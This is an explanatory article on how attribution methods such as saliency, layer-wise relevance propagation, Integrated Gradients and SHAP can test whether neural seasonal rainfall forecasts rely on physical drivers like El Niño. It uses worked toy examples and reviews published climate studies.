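# Checking with attribution methods whether neural seasonal rainfall forecasts rely on physical drivers

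## Seasonal rainfall forecasts and what a network may have learned

Forecasters issue seasonal forecasts weeks to months ahead to predict average conditions over about three months. A rainfall forecast usually gives the chances that the season will be wetter than normal, drier than normal, or in between. Forecasters have long calculated these chances with physical models of the ocean and atmosphere, or from statistical relations between past ocean temperatures and past rainfall. More recently, researchers have trained neural networks for the same task. These networks learn a relation between inputs and outputs from many examples. A network can forecast rainfall from a map of ocean temperatures without containing any equations of physics, so its accuracy does not show how it produces its forecasts. To investigate this, researchers use attribution methods, which score each input's contribution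 to a single forecast. They draw the scores as an attribution map and compare it with what climate scientists know about the causes of rain.

### Why the odds change months ahead

Forecasters can predict individual weather systems at most 10 to 15 days ahead, according to *Artificial Intelligence for Prediction of Climate Extremes* (2023), a review by Materia, Palma García and colleagues. Beyond that, they can predict only tendencies, such as whether a season is likely to be wetter or drier than usual. This is possible because the ocean and land surface change far more slowly than the atmosphere, and their state makes some conditions more likely over a whole season. The land surface helps predict the weather for weeks to a few months ahead, and the ocean for up to several years.

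The largest of these slow swings is the El Niño–Southern Oscillation (ENSO), in which the tropical Pacific moves irregularly between a warm state, El Niño, and a cool one, La Niña. The current event shows how slowly it changes. According to the Climate Prediction Center's *ENSO* (2026), a status report from the US government's seasonal forecasting office, most of the equatorial Pacific was cooler than average until February 2026. Warm water then appeared in the far east of the basin, and from mid-April the warmth built up gradually across its eastern half. By late November the sea surface temperature (SST) in the far east was 5.2°C above normal. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) ranks the event as the strongest since records began in 1950, according to Xinhua's *Record-breaking El Nino set to continue until at least March 2027* (2026). An anomaly (a departure from normal) this large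 takes more than a few weeks to disappear. WMO's *El Niño/La Niña Update (November 2026)* (2026) puts the chance of El Niño conditions at almost 100% for January to March 2027 and 80% for March to May.

Barnston, in *How ENSO Leads to a Cascade of Global Impacts*, explains how warm water affects distant rainfall. The water heats and moistens the air above it, and more thunderstorms form over the central and eastern tropical Pacific. As their vapour condenses, it releases heat high in the atmosphere. This heat strengthens the Hadley circulation, in which air rises near the equator, flows towards the poles and sinks over the subtropics. The stronger circulation alters the jet stream, the fast west-to-east wind at high altitude. In an El Niño winter, the jet over the North Pacific tends to extend to North America, bringing more storms than usual to the southern United States. Climate scientists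 call such a link a teleconnection. Some teleconnections are more dependable than others. During El Niño, Indonesia and northern South America usually turn dry, while southeastern South America, equatorial East Africa and the southern United States usually turn wet.

As Barnston stresses, a strong El Niño makes these effects more likely but does not guarantee them. During the strong event of 2015–16, forecasters expected a wet winter in California, but the drought continued. One reason is chance, since a handful of storms can determine whether a season is wet or dry. Another is that El Niño events differ. Simon Mason, a climate scientist at the Stockholm Environment Institute, argues in SEI's *What (not) to expect when you're expecting El Niño* that a single temperature index describes the 2026 event poorly, because the warming is unusually far east and most of the world's other oceans are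 also hot. The Atlantic and Indian Oceans may modify the effects of the Pacific or add their own. WMO's *Global Seasonal Climate Update for November-December-January 2026* (2026) lists the state of all three oceans among the season's drivers, which are physical conditions that change the odds of a wet or dry season. A good forecast may therefore draw on several regions, so a correct attribution map need not show a single bright patch in the Pacific.

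### Dynamical models, statistical forecasts and the shortage of years

A dynamical model starts from the best estimate of the present ocean, atmosphere, land and sea ice, and steps the equations of their motion forward in time. Forecasters run it many times from slightly different starting states, and the share of runs that end up wet gives the odds of a wet season. SEAS5, the system of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, makes 51 such runs at the start of every month. The physics is explicit, but the models need so much computation that they have to use coarse grids, and they represent processes too small for the grid only with approximate formulas. The runs then drift away from the real climate. *Evaluating seasonal forecast improvements over the past two decades* found clear gains in the tropics. Outside the tropics, it found strong gains only in northern winter, over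 the North Pacific and North America, and related these closely to better forecasts of tropical SST and better simulation of the link from ENSO.

A statistical forecast skips the intermediate steps and learns the relation between the earlier state and the later rain directly. In its simplest form it is a regression:

rainfall anomaly = *a* + *b* × (Pacific temperature anomaly)

If *b* is 20 millimetres per degree, every extra degree of Pacific warmth adds 20 millimetres to the forecast, and anyone can judge whether that makes physical sense. A neural network replaces the line with layers of weighted sums, each passed through a simple nonlinear function. It can therefore represent cases that a straight line misses, such as a warm Pacific that matters only when the Indian Ocean is cool. However, the network has no single number equivalent to *b*, because the effect of one degree of warmth depends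 on the rest of the map.

Training that many weights takes a lot of data, and seasonal forecasting has little. Useful observations cover roughly 40 to 100 years. In *Data-driven Seasonal Climate Predictions via Variational Inference and Transformers*, Palma, Peraza and colleagues (2025) point out that a weather model can learn from many separate situations within one year, but a seasonal model may get only one independent sample a year. Using monthly values helps less than it seems to, because ocean conditions are very similar from one month to the next. A network with thousands of weights can memorise the sixty winters it was trained on, and it will then fail to predict new ones.

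The common remedy is to train on simulated climates. Palma and colleagues used about 20,000 simulated years, from a hundred runs of four climate models, with each run covering 1880 to 2080. Other researchers have done the same for winter rainfall in the western United States. Palma and colleagues then tested their network on real seasons from 2001 to 2021, forecasting one month ahead. The correlation between forecast and observed rainfall was above 0.7 in Indonesia in three of the four seasons, and 0.5 to 0.7 in places such as northern South America. SEAS5 was better over most of the tropics, but the network outperformed it in some regions elsewhere, including parts of Europe and North America.

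Climate models misrepresent some teleconnections, and a network trained on their simulations can learn these errors along with the physics. A map of where the forecasts succeed does not show what the network relies on. Good results in Indonesia are consistent with a network having learned ENSO, and Palma and colleagues call the signals physically realistic. But in the inland areas where their network outperformed SEAS5, they could not tell whether it had better captured teleconnections or the influence of the local land surface.

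### Skill

The Climate Prediction Center's *Skill Score Explanation* defines a forecast's skill as its performance relative to a standard, often the 30-year average. Seasonal rainfall forecasts commonly use three categories: below, near and above normal. In the scheme that Barnston et al. (2010) describe, a 30-year base period sets the boundaries between categories so that each starts out equally likely, which means a random guess is right a third of the time.

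Take a map of 30 squares on which the forecast names the most likely category for each. Guessing would give 10 hits. Suppose the forecast gets 16. The Heidke skill score, which *Seasonal Verification Part 2*, a post on the US government's ENSO blog, explains, compares the hits gained beyond chance with the most that anyone could gain:

100 × (16 − 10) / (30 − 10) = 30

A perfect map scores 100, a map that does no better than chance scores 0, and a map with no hits scores −50. The score does not depend on how confident the forecast was, so forecasters also check its reliability. When they gave a 50% chance of a wet season, the season should have turned out wet about half the time. Because both checks only compare forecasts with outcomes, a forecast that is right for a bad reason passes them as easily as any other, provided that reason also holds in the test years.

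### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a pattern that predicts well in the training data but has no lasting link to the outcome. The standard illustration is Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to understand spoken questions. According to the survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), Hans was reading his questioners' faces and could not answer when no face was in view.

The best-known machine case also involves horses. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared a deep neural network with an older type of image classifier on a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. Both recognised horses with high accuracy, but the network's attribution scores lay on the horse and its rider, while the older classifier's lay mostly in the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures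 carried a tag naming their source. Cutting out the tag sharply lowered the older classifier's score for "horse" and left the network's almost unchanged. When the researchers pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the older classifier's output changed from car to horse.

The neural network also used a shortcut. It recognised some aeroplanes partly by the padding at the edges of the image, which was mostly plain blue for aeroplanes. People who inspected the maps one by one had missed this, and the researchers found it only when they used a computer to sort large numbers of maps into groups. Neither problem was apparent from the accuracy figures. The researchers had only suspected the use of the tag from the map, and they confirmed it with the edited pictures.

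A climate shortcut could be much harder to spot. In a region where winters have become drier over several decades while the oceans have warmed, a network given SST maps could learn that a warm ocean, averaged over the whole map, goes with a dry winter. It would in effect be inferring the date from the ocean temperature. If 12 of the 21 test winters fall in the dry category, as defined by an earlier and wetter base period, a network that always predicts "dry" gets 12 hits where chance would give 7. Its Heidke score is 100 × (12 − 7) / (21 − 7), or about 36. This is higher than the score in the worked example above, yet the network cannot distinguish an El Niño winter from a La Niña winter two years later.

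The numbers here are invented, but studies have found both a large warming trend in seasonal forecasts and a way that a trend can inflate a score. *Why Do DJF 2023/24 Upper‐Level 200‐hPa Geopotential Height Forecasts Look Different*, a study of dynamical forecasts for that winter, found that in recent El Niño winters the warming trend in forecasts of the upper atmosphere was nearly as large as the El Niño signal. In *Taking the Garbage Out of Data-Driven Prediction Across Climate Timescales*, Furtado, Molina and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to predict temperature in the US Southwest four months ahead and tested it on 2002 to 2024. When they estimated the warming trend from the training years alone, as a real forecaster would have to, they subtracted about 0.03°C per decade. When they included the test years, they subtracted about 0.10°C per decade, and the errors shrank. This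 example concerns temperature rather than rain, and the problem is future information leaking into the data rather than a shortcut inside the network, but in both cases the score improves although the network has learned nothing more about the ocean.

Some uses of the trend are legitimate. Materia and colleagues count trends in greenhouse gases among the real sources of predictability, and if warming is drying the region, the forecast should include the trend. It becomes a problem when it replaces information about the state of the ocean in a particular year, which a seasonal forecast is supposed to add. Palma and colleagues therefore modelled the trend with a separate, simple curve and scored the network on the year-to-year variation. This removes one known shortcut but does not protect against shortcuts that nobody has thought of.

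### Three claims that need separate evidence

The question is whether a network responds to the drivers that cause the rain, and whether an attribution map can show it. Suppose the map for a wet-winter forecast in the southern United States highlights the tropical Pacific. The conclusion that the network has learned El Niño and that the forecast is sound combines three different claims.

An attribution method is faithful if its maps reflect what the network computes. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), a paper on language processing, separates faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation, and warns that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. The warning also applies to climate. Specialists expect to see the Pacific on an attribution map for seasonal rainfall, so few would question a method that tended to highlight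 it regardless of what the network did.

Even a perfectly faithful attribution map may not establish that a network uses a known physical driver. High scores over the Pacific could mean that the network responds to El Niño, in which the Pacific is warm compared with the rest of the tropics, or that it responds to general warmth and uses Pacific points to detect it. In late 2026, with most of the world's oceans warmer than average, both kinds of network would receive a strong signal. The direction of the effect also matters, because the same warm water should raise the odds of rain in the southern United States and lower them in Indonesia. An unfamiliar bright patch on the map may be a shortcut or a teleconnection that nobody has yet described.

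A network may respond to El Niño in the right direction and still forecast badly, because ENSO has little influence on the region or because the climate model that supplied the training data exaggerated the link. Ocean conditions may also differ from any in the training data, and networks tend to extrapolate poorly. These failures matter outside research. WMO's *Record-breaking El Niño set to continue until at least March 2027* (2026) describes United Nations agencies using advance forecasts of the present event to prepare for floods and droughts. Such users need a forecast that has skill in years not used for training, probabilities that match outcomes, and some reason to expect the learned relation to hold next season. Attribution helps mainly with the last requirement. It would matter less if the test record were long, but with only about twenty test winters, a few lucky hits can make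 a poor forecast look respectable.

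## How attribution methods divide a forecast among its inputs

An attribution method starts from a trained network, one input map and one number the network computed from that map. Five methods are common in climate research: saliency, Input×Gradient, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), Integrated Gradients and SHAP. They can score the inputs differently for the same network and forecast, and a network with two inputs can show why.

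Suppose a small network forecasts the rainfall anomaly *f* on some coast from two temperature anomalies, *P* for the tropical Pacific and *A* for the tropical Atlantic:

*f* = 0.5 × max(0, *P*) + max(0, *P* + *A* − 1)

Each "max" is a hidden node, which adds up its inputs and passes the sum on only if it is above zero. The −1 is a bias, a constant that the network adds whatever the input. A warm Pacific brings some rain by itself, and more rain falls once the two anomalies together exceed one degree. With *P* = 2 and *A* = 1, the first node contributes 1 and the second contributes 2, so the forecast is 3. If only the Atlantic were at its normal temperature, the forecast would be 2; if only the Pacific were, it would be 0. Part of the rain depends on both oceans at once, so there is more than one reasonable way to divide the 3 between them.

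### Saliency and Input×Gradient

Saliency is the gradient of the forecast, the rate at which it changes as one input changes and the others stay fixed:

score of input *i* = ∂f/∂xᵢ

The computer runs the network forwards and then passes derivatives back from the output to the inputs, as it does during training. In the example, the scores are 1.5 for the Pacific and 1 for the Atlantic, so an extra tenth of a degree in the Pacific would add 0.15 to the forecast. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026) point out in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* that weather forecasters have long used adjoint models to calculate the same quantity for dynamical models.

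This is a sensitivity, which describes what a small further change would do but not how much of the 3 came from each ocean. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) makes the same distinction between the response to infinitesimal changes and the effect of an input relative to a baseline, the reference input against which an attribution explains the forecast.

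The gradient with respect to an input can differ completely from that input's contribution to the output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example 1 − max(0, 1 − *x*), which rises from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At *x* = 2 the gradient is zero, although *x* accounts for the whole rise. If a rainfall forecast levels off in very strong El Niño years, its saliency map could likewise be blank over the Pacific in the years when the Pacific mattered most.

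Input×Gradient multiplies each gradient by the value of the input:

score of input *i* = xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ

*Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) describes the result as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input were set to zero. The scores here are (3, 1), and the estimate is exact in this case because the forecast falls by 3 without the Pacific anomaly and by 1 without the Atlantic anomaly. But the scores add up to 4 for a forecast of 3. One unit of rain needs both oceans, and the method includes it in both scores. The surplus of 1 equals the size of the formula's bias of −1, which lowers the forecast but belongs to neither input.

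### Layer-wise relevance propagation

LRP divides the forecast itself, working backwards through the network one layer at a time. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced it for image classifiers. The method first runs the network forwards and stores the output of every node. It then gives the output node a relevance equal to the forecast and shares this among the nodes in the layer below, according to how much each contributed to the output node's sum. It repeats this sharing layer by layer until it reaches the inputs.

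Write zᵢⱼ for the amount that node *i* sends to node *j*, which is the output of *i* times the weight of the connection. Write zⱼ for everything that arrives at *j*, including the bias. The basic rule is then

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) × Rⱼ

In the example, the output node starts with relevance 3. The first hidden node contributed 1 to the output and the second contributed 2, so they receive relevances of 1 and 2. The first node passes its 1 to the Pacific. The second node's inputs were 2 from the Pacific, 1 from the Atlantic and −1 from the bias, a total of 2. It therefore passes 2/2 × 2 = 2 to the Pacific and 1/2 × 2 = 1 to the Atlantic. The final scores are 3 for the Pacific and 1 for the Atlantic, which again add up to 4.

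Bach and colleagues give the size of this error. A node with bias bⱼ passes down Rⱼ × (1 − bⱼ/zⱼ) in total, so the bias can absorb or add relevance. Here the second node receives a relevance of 2 and passes down 3. The scores equal those of Input×Gradient because, as Shrikumar and colleagues proved, the two methods agree in any network built from piecewise linear functions such as max(0, *x*), as long as the denominators include the biases.

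LRP is a family of rules that behave differently. The epsilon rule adds a small constant ε to the denominator, with the same sign as zⱼ. Without this constant, a node whose inputs almost cancel has a denominator near zero and can produce very large scores. The constant also absorbs some relevance, so with ε = 0.1 at every step, the scores in the example shrink to about (2.8, 0.9).

The alpha-beta rule treats the positive and negative contributions to a node separately, with weights α and β:

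Rᵢ = Σⱼ (α × zᵢⱼ⁺ / zⱼ⁺ − β × zᵢⱼ⁻ / zⱼ⁻) × Rⱼ, where α − β = 1

The plus and minus signs mark the positive and negative parts. According to *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2016), α = 2 and β = 1 give sharp, nice-looking heatmaps, though this describes their appearance, not their faithfulness. Climate researchers have often used α = 1 and β = 0, which passes back only positive contributions. In the example, this removes the negative bias from the denominator. The second node then splits its 2 in the ratio 2 to 1, and the scores become (2.33, 0.67), which now add up to 3.

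The positive-only rule can hide an input that works against the forecast. Suppose the Atlantic is half a degree cooler than normal, so that *A* = −0.5 and the forecast is 1.5 instead of 2. The basic rule gives the Atlantic −0.5. The positive-only rule gives it 0 and credits the whole 1.5 to the Pacific, so the map doesn't show that the cool Atlantic lowered the rainfall forecast.

Toms, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2019), in *Physically Interpretable Neural Networks for the Geosciences*, brought LRP into climate research with a positive-only rule. They applied it to networks that choose between two categories, to find the evidence for the chosen one. They advised against the rule for networks that predict a quantity, because inputs that lower the output matter as much as those that raise it, and suggested predicting categories instead. Higgs and colleagues agree that the rule can distort the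 balance of opposing effects, but say it may suit studies of what drives extremes such as heavy rainfall.

For the last step, from the first hidden layer to the ocean map, Toms and colleagues used another rule, which divides relevance in proportion to the squared weights, regardless of the ocean point's temperature. In the example, the second node has equal weights for both oceans, so it would give each of them 1, for final scores of (2, 1). With this rule, a point can score highly in a year when its temperature is exactly normal, so a bright patch does not necessarily mark unusual ocean temperatures.

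Sundararajan and colleagues raise the more basic objection that two networks giving the same output for every possible input should receive the same attributions, a condition LRP can break. Suppose the example network gains two hidden nodes, each equal to max(0, *A*), and the output adds one and subtracts the other. The nodes always cancel, so no forecast changes. But the positive-only rule counts the added node and skips the subtracted one, which moves the scores from (2.33, 0.67) to (1.75, 1.25). Training can arrive at either version, depending on the random starting weights. A difference between two LRP maps may therefore reflect the networks' internal structure, even if both networks use the oceans in the same way.

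### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues designed Integrated Gradients to cope with flat spots without depending on the wiring. The user picks a baseline x′. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline to the actual input *x*, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies the average by the distance that each input has moved:

score of input *i* = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + t(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dt

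In practice the computer replaces the integral with 20 to 300 small steps. With zero anomalies as the baseline, the Pacific warms from 0 to 2 degrees along the path while the Atlantic warms from 0 to 1. The second node is off for the first third of the path, where the two anomalies add up to less than one degree, and on for the rest. The gradient for the Atlantic is therefore 0 and then 1, which averages 0.67, and the Atlantic scores 1 × 0.67 = 0.67. The gradient for the Pacific averages 0.5 + 0.67 = 1.17, and the Pacific scores 2 × 1.17 = 2.33.

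The scores add up to 3, the forecast minus the network's output at the baseline. Integrated Gradients has this property, called completeness, for any standard network. The bias no longer causes a surplus because it is present at both ends of the path. Completeness checks only the total, so scores of (0, 3) would also pass.

### SHAP

SHAP comes from game theory, where Shapley values divide the winnings of a team among its players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied the idea to the inputs of a model. The method adds the inputs one at a time, notes how much each one changes the output, and averages over every order in which they could be added. For *n* inputs,

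score of input *i* = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S and i) − f(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out *i*, |S| is the number of inputs in the set, and f(S) is the output when the network has only the inputs in S. The network needs a value for every input, so the user takes the missing values from a baseline.

With two inputs there are only two orders. If the Pacific comes first, it raises the forecast from 0 to 2, and the Atlantic then raises it to 3. If the Atlantic comes first, it adds nothing, and the Pacific then adds 3. The average for the Pacific is 2.5 and for the Atlantic 0.5. The scores so far are:

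| Method | Pacific | Atlantic | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 1.5 | 1 | does not apply |
| Input×Gradient | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| LRP, basic rule | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| LRP, epsilon rule (ε = 0.1) | 2.8 | 0.9 | 3.7 |
| LRP, positive contributions only | 2.33 | 0.67 | 3 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | 2.33 | 0.67 | 3 |
| SHAP, zero baseline | 2.5 | 0.5 | 3 |

Integrated Gradients and SHAP both explain the rise from 0 to 3, but Integrated Gradients warms the two oceans together, while SHAP switches on first one and then the other. The methods differ more in an example from Sundararajan and colleagues, where the output is the smaller of two inputs, as when rain depends on whichever of two ingredients is scarcer. If the inputs rise from zero to 1 and 3, Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the smaller input, and SHAP gives half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues introduced Integrated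 Gradients, yet they call the choice between these answers somewhat subjective.

Each method has nevertheless been proved to be the only one with certain properties. Lundberg and Lee show that only Shapley values have these three: the scores add up correctly, a missing input scores nothing, and an input's score never falls when a change to the model makes its contribution larger. Sundararajan and colleagues show that among methods that follow a single path, only the one using a straight line always treats interchangeable inputs alike. The proofs do not conflict, because the first covers only inputs that are either present or absent, and the second excludes averages over several paths. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of these methods, concludes that asking which of two methods is correct usually makes little sense, since the answer depends on which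 properties the user wants. That is fair for the definitions, but a definition can still be poorly approximated, and a reader can still mistake a map for the answer to a different question.

SHAP values have to be approximated, because an ocean map with 10,000 points has 2 to the power 10,000 possible sets of inputs. Even adding the points one at a time in a single order takes 10,000 runs of the network. Kernel SHAP runs the network on a sample of sets and fits a weighted regression to the results. Deep SHAP calculates the values for small parts of the network and passes them backwards, much as LRP does.

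Ocean temperatures in different places vary together, which creates a harder problem. SHAP had to run the network with a warm Atlantic beside a normal Pacific, and on a real map it would mix El Niño values at some points with normal values at their neighbours. No such ocean has ever existed, and nothing in training determines how the network responds to it. Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline does somewhat better, because the midpoint of its path is a weaker El Niño of the same shape. But Higgs and colleagues warn that a path between two realistic states can pass through unrealistic ones. They add that nobody has yet measured how much such inputs distort attributions in realistic models of the Earth system.

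One solution is to fill each gap with the values that usually accompany the known inputs. Lundberg and Lee first defined SHAP in this conditional version, then assumed independent inputs to make the calculation manageable. Sarpong and Commey stress that the two versions agree only if the inputs are independent. Suppose that half of all past years had *P* = 0 and *A* = 0, and the other half had *P* = 2 and *A* = 1. The average forecast is 1.5, which leaves 1.5 to explain in a warm year. Filling the gaps independently gives scores of (1.25, 0.25). The conditional version gives (0.75, 0.75), because the state of either ocean can be inferred from the other.

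The conditional scores would be the same for a network that computed 1.5 × *P* and ignored the Atlantic. They measure how informative the Atlantic is about the forecast, but they cannot show whether the network uses it.

### The baseline decides which driver appears to matter

Attribution needs a baseline even when the model is a simple regression. If a regression adds 20 millimetres of rain per degree of Pacific warmth, a Pacific 2 degrees above normal contributes 40 millimetres compared with a normal year, but 10 compared with a year when the Pacific was 1.5 degrees above normal.

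The scores in the two-ocean example change if the baseline is another El Niño year, with *P* = 2 and *A* = 0, instead of zero. The network forecasts 2 for that year, so the difference to explain is 1. Integrated Gradients and SHAP both assign 0 to the Pacific, which is the same in both years, and 1 to the Atlantic. The forecast seemed to depend mainly on the Pacific when compared with a normal year, but it depends entirely on the Atlantic when compared with another El Niño year, and both statements are true of the same network and forecast.

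The choice of baseline can also hide a driver's effect. If the Pacific anomaly is again 2 degrees and the Atlantic anomaly is −1.5, the forecast is 1, half of what it would be with a normal Atlantic. Integrated Gradients from zero gives the Atlantic a score of 0, because the second node stays off along the whole path. Saliency, Input×Gradient and LRP also give it 0, and SHAP from zero gives it −0.5. When the baseline is the El Niño year with a normal Atlantic, Integrated Gradients and SHAP both give it −1, which is the score a forecaster needs to explain why this El Niño looks less wet than usual.

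Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022), in *Carefully choose the baseline*, showed the same effect on maps from a climate model. They used 80 simulations of the years 1850 to 2100, all with the same greenhouse gases and other outside influences but differing by chance. They trained a small network on 70 of the simulations. Its input was a map of one year's air temperature at 10,512 points, and its target was the global mean temperature for that year averaged over all 80 simulations. The averaging removes chance variations such as El Niño, so the network had to separate the warming from those variations in the input map. Its average error on the other ten simulations was about 0.07°C.

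The researchers then took one map, the year 2022 in one simulation, for which the network gave 15.4°C. They explained this output against four baselines:

| Baseline | Output at the baseline | Difference to explain | Where the scores were largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0°C everywhere | about 0°C | +15.4°C | a broad belt from 55°S to 55°N, and part of Antarctica |
| Average of 1850–1880 | 14.1°C | +1.3°C | the Himalayas, eastern Asia, the Americas, the Southern Ocean and the North Pacific |
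| The year 2025 | 15.7°C | −0.3°C | the North Pacific and the Southern Ocean |
| Average of 2070–2100 | 18°C | −2.6°C | the Himalayas, eastern Asia, North America, the Southern Ocean and the North Pacific |

The first map shows how much each region contributes to keeping the Earth above freezing, and the tropics dominate it because they are hot. The second shows contributions to the warming since the nineteenth century. The deep tropics matter less in this map, while the Himalayas, which hardly mattered in the first, become one of the main regions. The Arctic scores low despite its strong warming. Mamalakis and colleagues suspect that temperatures there vary too much from year to year to be a reliable sign of global change.

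The third baseline is the most relevant to checks for El Niño. The eastern tropical Pacific had a strong El Niño–Southern Oscillation pattern in the simulated year 2025 that was missing in 2022, but the map did not highlight it. This was the desired result, because the network's task required it to ignore such swings. Someone who saw only the first map, with its bright tropics, could easily have concluded that the network relied on El Niño.

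Integrated Gradients and Deep SHAP gave almost identical maps for each baseline. Mamalakis and colleagues attribute this agreement to the simple network and the nearly linear task, and the two-ocean example shows that the methods can differ when inputs interact. Their experiment explains a single map with a single network, so it cannot show how much the baseline would matter in a rainfall forecast, but it does show that changing the baseline can completely rearrange an attribution map without any change to the network.

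Saliency needs no baseline because it does not divide up a difference. Input×Gradient uses an input of zero as its baseline, even if the user is unaware of it. Basic LRP uses the same baseline, while other LRP rules imply their own, which can differ from node to node. The meaning of zero depends on how the researcher prepared the data. For raw temperatures, it is an ocean at 0°C. For anomalies, it is the average of a base period, and if that period was decades ago, the difference to explain includes the warming since then. For late 2026, an attribution map with that baseline would mix the effect of El Niño with the effect of the warming trend. A recent year without an El Niño would be a better baseline for separating them.

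For networks that choose among categories, Mamalakis and colleagues recommend a single baseline that carries no information, so that the network gives every category the same probability. With three rainfall categories, each should get a probability of one third. An ocean at exactly normal temperatures may not meet this condition, because the network may have learned to associate those temperatures with near-normal rain. Researchers can check by running the network on the baseline and looking at the probabilities it gives.

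### How single maps become published figures

A forecasting study may produce thousands of attribution maps but print only four. To make those four, researchers choose an output to explain, average the maps, and decide on signs and colours.

The methods above all explain one number, but a rainfall network may produce a map or a set of probabilities, so researchers often take the average over a region. If the warm Pacific makes the north of the region drier and the south wetter by the same amount, the Pacific gets a score of zero because the two effects cancel in the average.

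When a network forecasts categories, researchers usually apply the attribution method to its raw score for one category, before the final softmax step turns the scores into probabilities. Toms and colleagues did this because the raw score is an unscaled measure of the network's confidence. Another reason, from Shrikumar and colleagues, is that probabilities cannot exceed 100%, so when several inputs support the same category, each gets a smaller share and strong evidence looks weak.

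But raw scores can credit an input that has no effect on the forecast probabilities. Suppose the scores for wet, normal and dry are 2, 1 and 0, which softmax converts to 67%, 24% and 9%. An input that adds 1 to all three scores leaves the probabilities unchanged, but an attribution map for the wet category still credits it with 1. Shrikumar and colleagues avoid this by first subtracting the average over the categories.

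Averaging maps over years shows what they have in common but hides their differences. Toms and colleagues trained a network to tell El Niño from La Niña and averaged the LRP maps of 337 El Niño months. The average map showed a single bright area in the tropical Pacific. The individual maps varied more. The network had relied on the central Pacific in 1987 and on the eastern Pacific in 1998, in line with the two known types of El Niño. Because El Niño's effects on rainfall depend on its type, a reader would want to know whether the network distinguishes the two types, which the average map cannot show.

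The map also depends on which years are averaged. For another network, which predicted temperature on the west coast of North America, Toms and colleagues averaged only the correct forecasts of warm conditions, from both training and test years. The network was wrong about a third of the time, so the map leaves out whatever misled it. Including training years also allows patterns the network has memorised to contribute. Some researchers average only the most confident forecasts, which raises a similar problem. A seasonal network is likely to be most confident during strong El Niño events, so the average will tend to show the Pacific even if the network relies on a shortcut in all other years.

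Positive and negative scores cancel in any average that includes both El Niño and La Niña years. In the regression above, a Pacific 2 degrees warmer than normal scores +40 millimetres and one 2 degrees cooler scores −40, so the mean is zero even though the Pacific is the only driver. Averaging absolute values prevents this, but then a network that wrongly predicts a drier southern United States during El Niño produces the same map as one that correctly predicts wetter conditions there. Higgs and colleagues also found that the families of methods differ more sharply in sign than in anything else they compared. Researchers can keep the signs and avoid the cancellation by averaging El Niño and La Niña years separately.

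The last step is choosing a colour scale. Toms and colleagues divided each map by its own maximum so that every month counted equally in the average. This makes a month with strong evidence for the forecast look the same as one with hardly any. Bach and colleagues found that when an image contains none of the objects a classifier can recognise, scaling its map to its own maximum can turn noise into prominent spots. They found that using a common scale for all images represented the classifier's decisions more accurately. The same problem arises with seasonal forecasts in years when ocean conditions are close to normal everywhere. A map for such a year, scaled to its own maximum, still has a brightest point, which may well lie in the Pacific.

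## Forecasts of El Niño and of ocean-driven temperature

Climate researchers first tried attribution on networks for which they already had a good idea of what the maps should show. If a network recognises El Niño, its attribution map should highlight the tropical Pacific. A map that highlights the Southern Ocean instead suggests a fault in the network or in the attribution method. This comparison is a test only if some results would count as failure, and it is stronger if the researchers specify those results before seeing the maps.

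### Recognising El Niño

Toms and colleagues began with the easiest case, a network that distinguishes El Niño from La Niña in monthly maps of sea surface temperature. The network had only two hidden layers of eight nodes each. After training on 654 months up to 1990, it classified all 168 later test months correctly, compared with 81.5% for a regression.

Toms and colleagues also used backward optimisation, which keeps the trained network's weights fixed and adjusts a map of zeros step by step to maximise the network's confidence that it shows El Niño. Unlike LRP, this method does not explain any particular month. In the tropical Pacific, the resulting map closely resembled the average observed El Niño in shape and strength. It did not in the Atlantic and some other regions, but the average LRP map gave those regions little relevance. LRP did give some relevance to the North Pacific, which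 they explain by a known correlation with ENSO.

A relevance map that did not highlight the tropical Pacific would have been a clear failure. The researchers had labelled each month with the Niño3.4 index, the average SST anomaly in a box in the east-central Pacific, and the input map included that box. They chose a familiar pattern to check the methods before applying them to unknown ones, but they did not say how much relevance elsewhere would have been too much.

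The input already contained the answer, so the network's lead over regression means less than it seems to. A linear formula that averaged the box would get almost every month right. The regression did worse because it compared the whole map with a fixed global pattern. This comparison therefore does not support Toms and colleagues' conclusion that the network's nonlinearity was important.

### Temperature on the west coast of North America

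Their second network made a real forecast, using SST north of 20°S to predict whether a point in western Canada would be warmer or colder than normal over a 60-day period. The researchers trained it on data from 1950 to 2000 and tested it on data from 2000 to 2018. It was right 67% of the time for the period 30 to 90 days ahead, compared with 50% by chance.

The test included about 7,000 daily maps, but the researchers interpolated these from monthly maps. Eighteen years contain only about 216 monthly maps, so the 67% is much less certain than it would be with 7,000 independent cases.

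Toms and colleagues then varied the date of the ocean map, from 180 days before the middle of the forecast period to 60 days after it. LRP and backward optimisation both highlighted mainly the tropical Pacific at 180 and 120 days before. The North Pacific became more important at 60 days before, and it dominated when the map was from the same time as the land temperature or 60 days later. Earlier research had identified both regions as sources of predictability for this coast. The regression map highlighted the tropical Pacific at every date.

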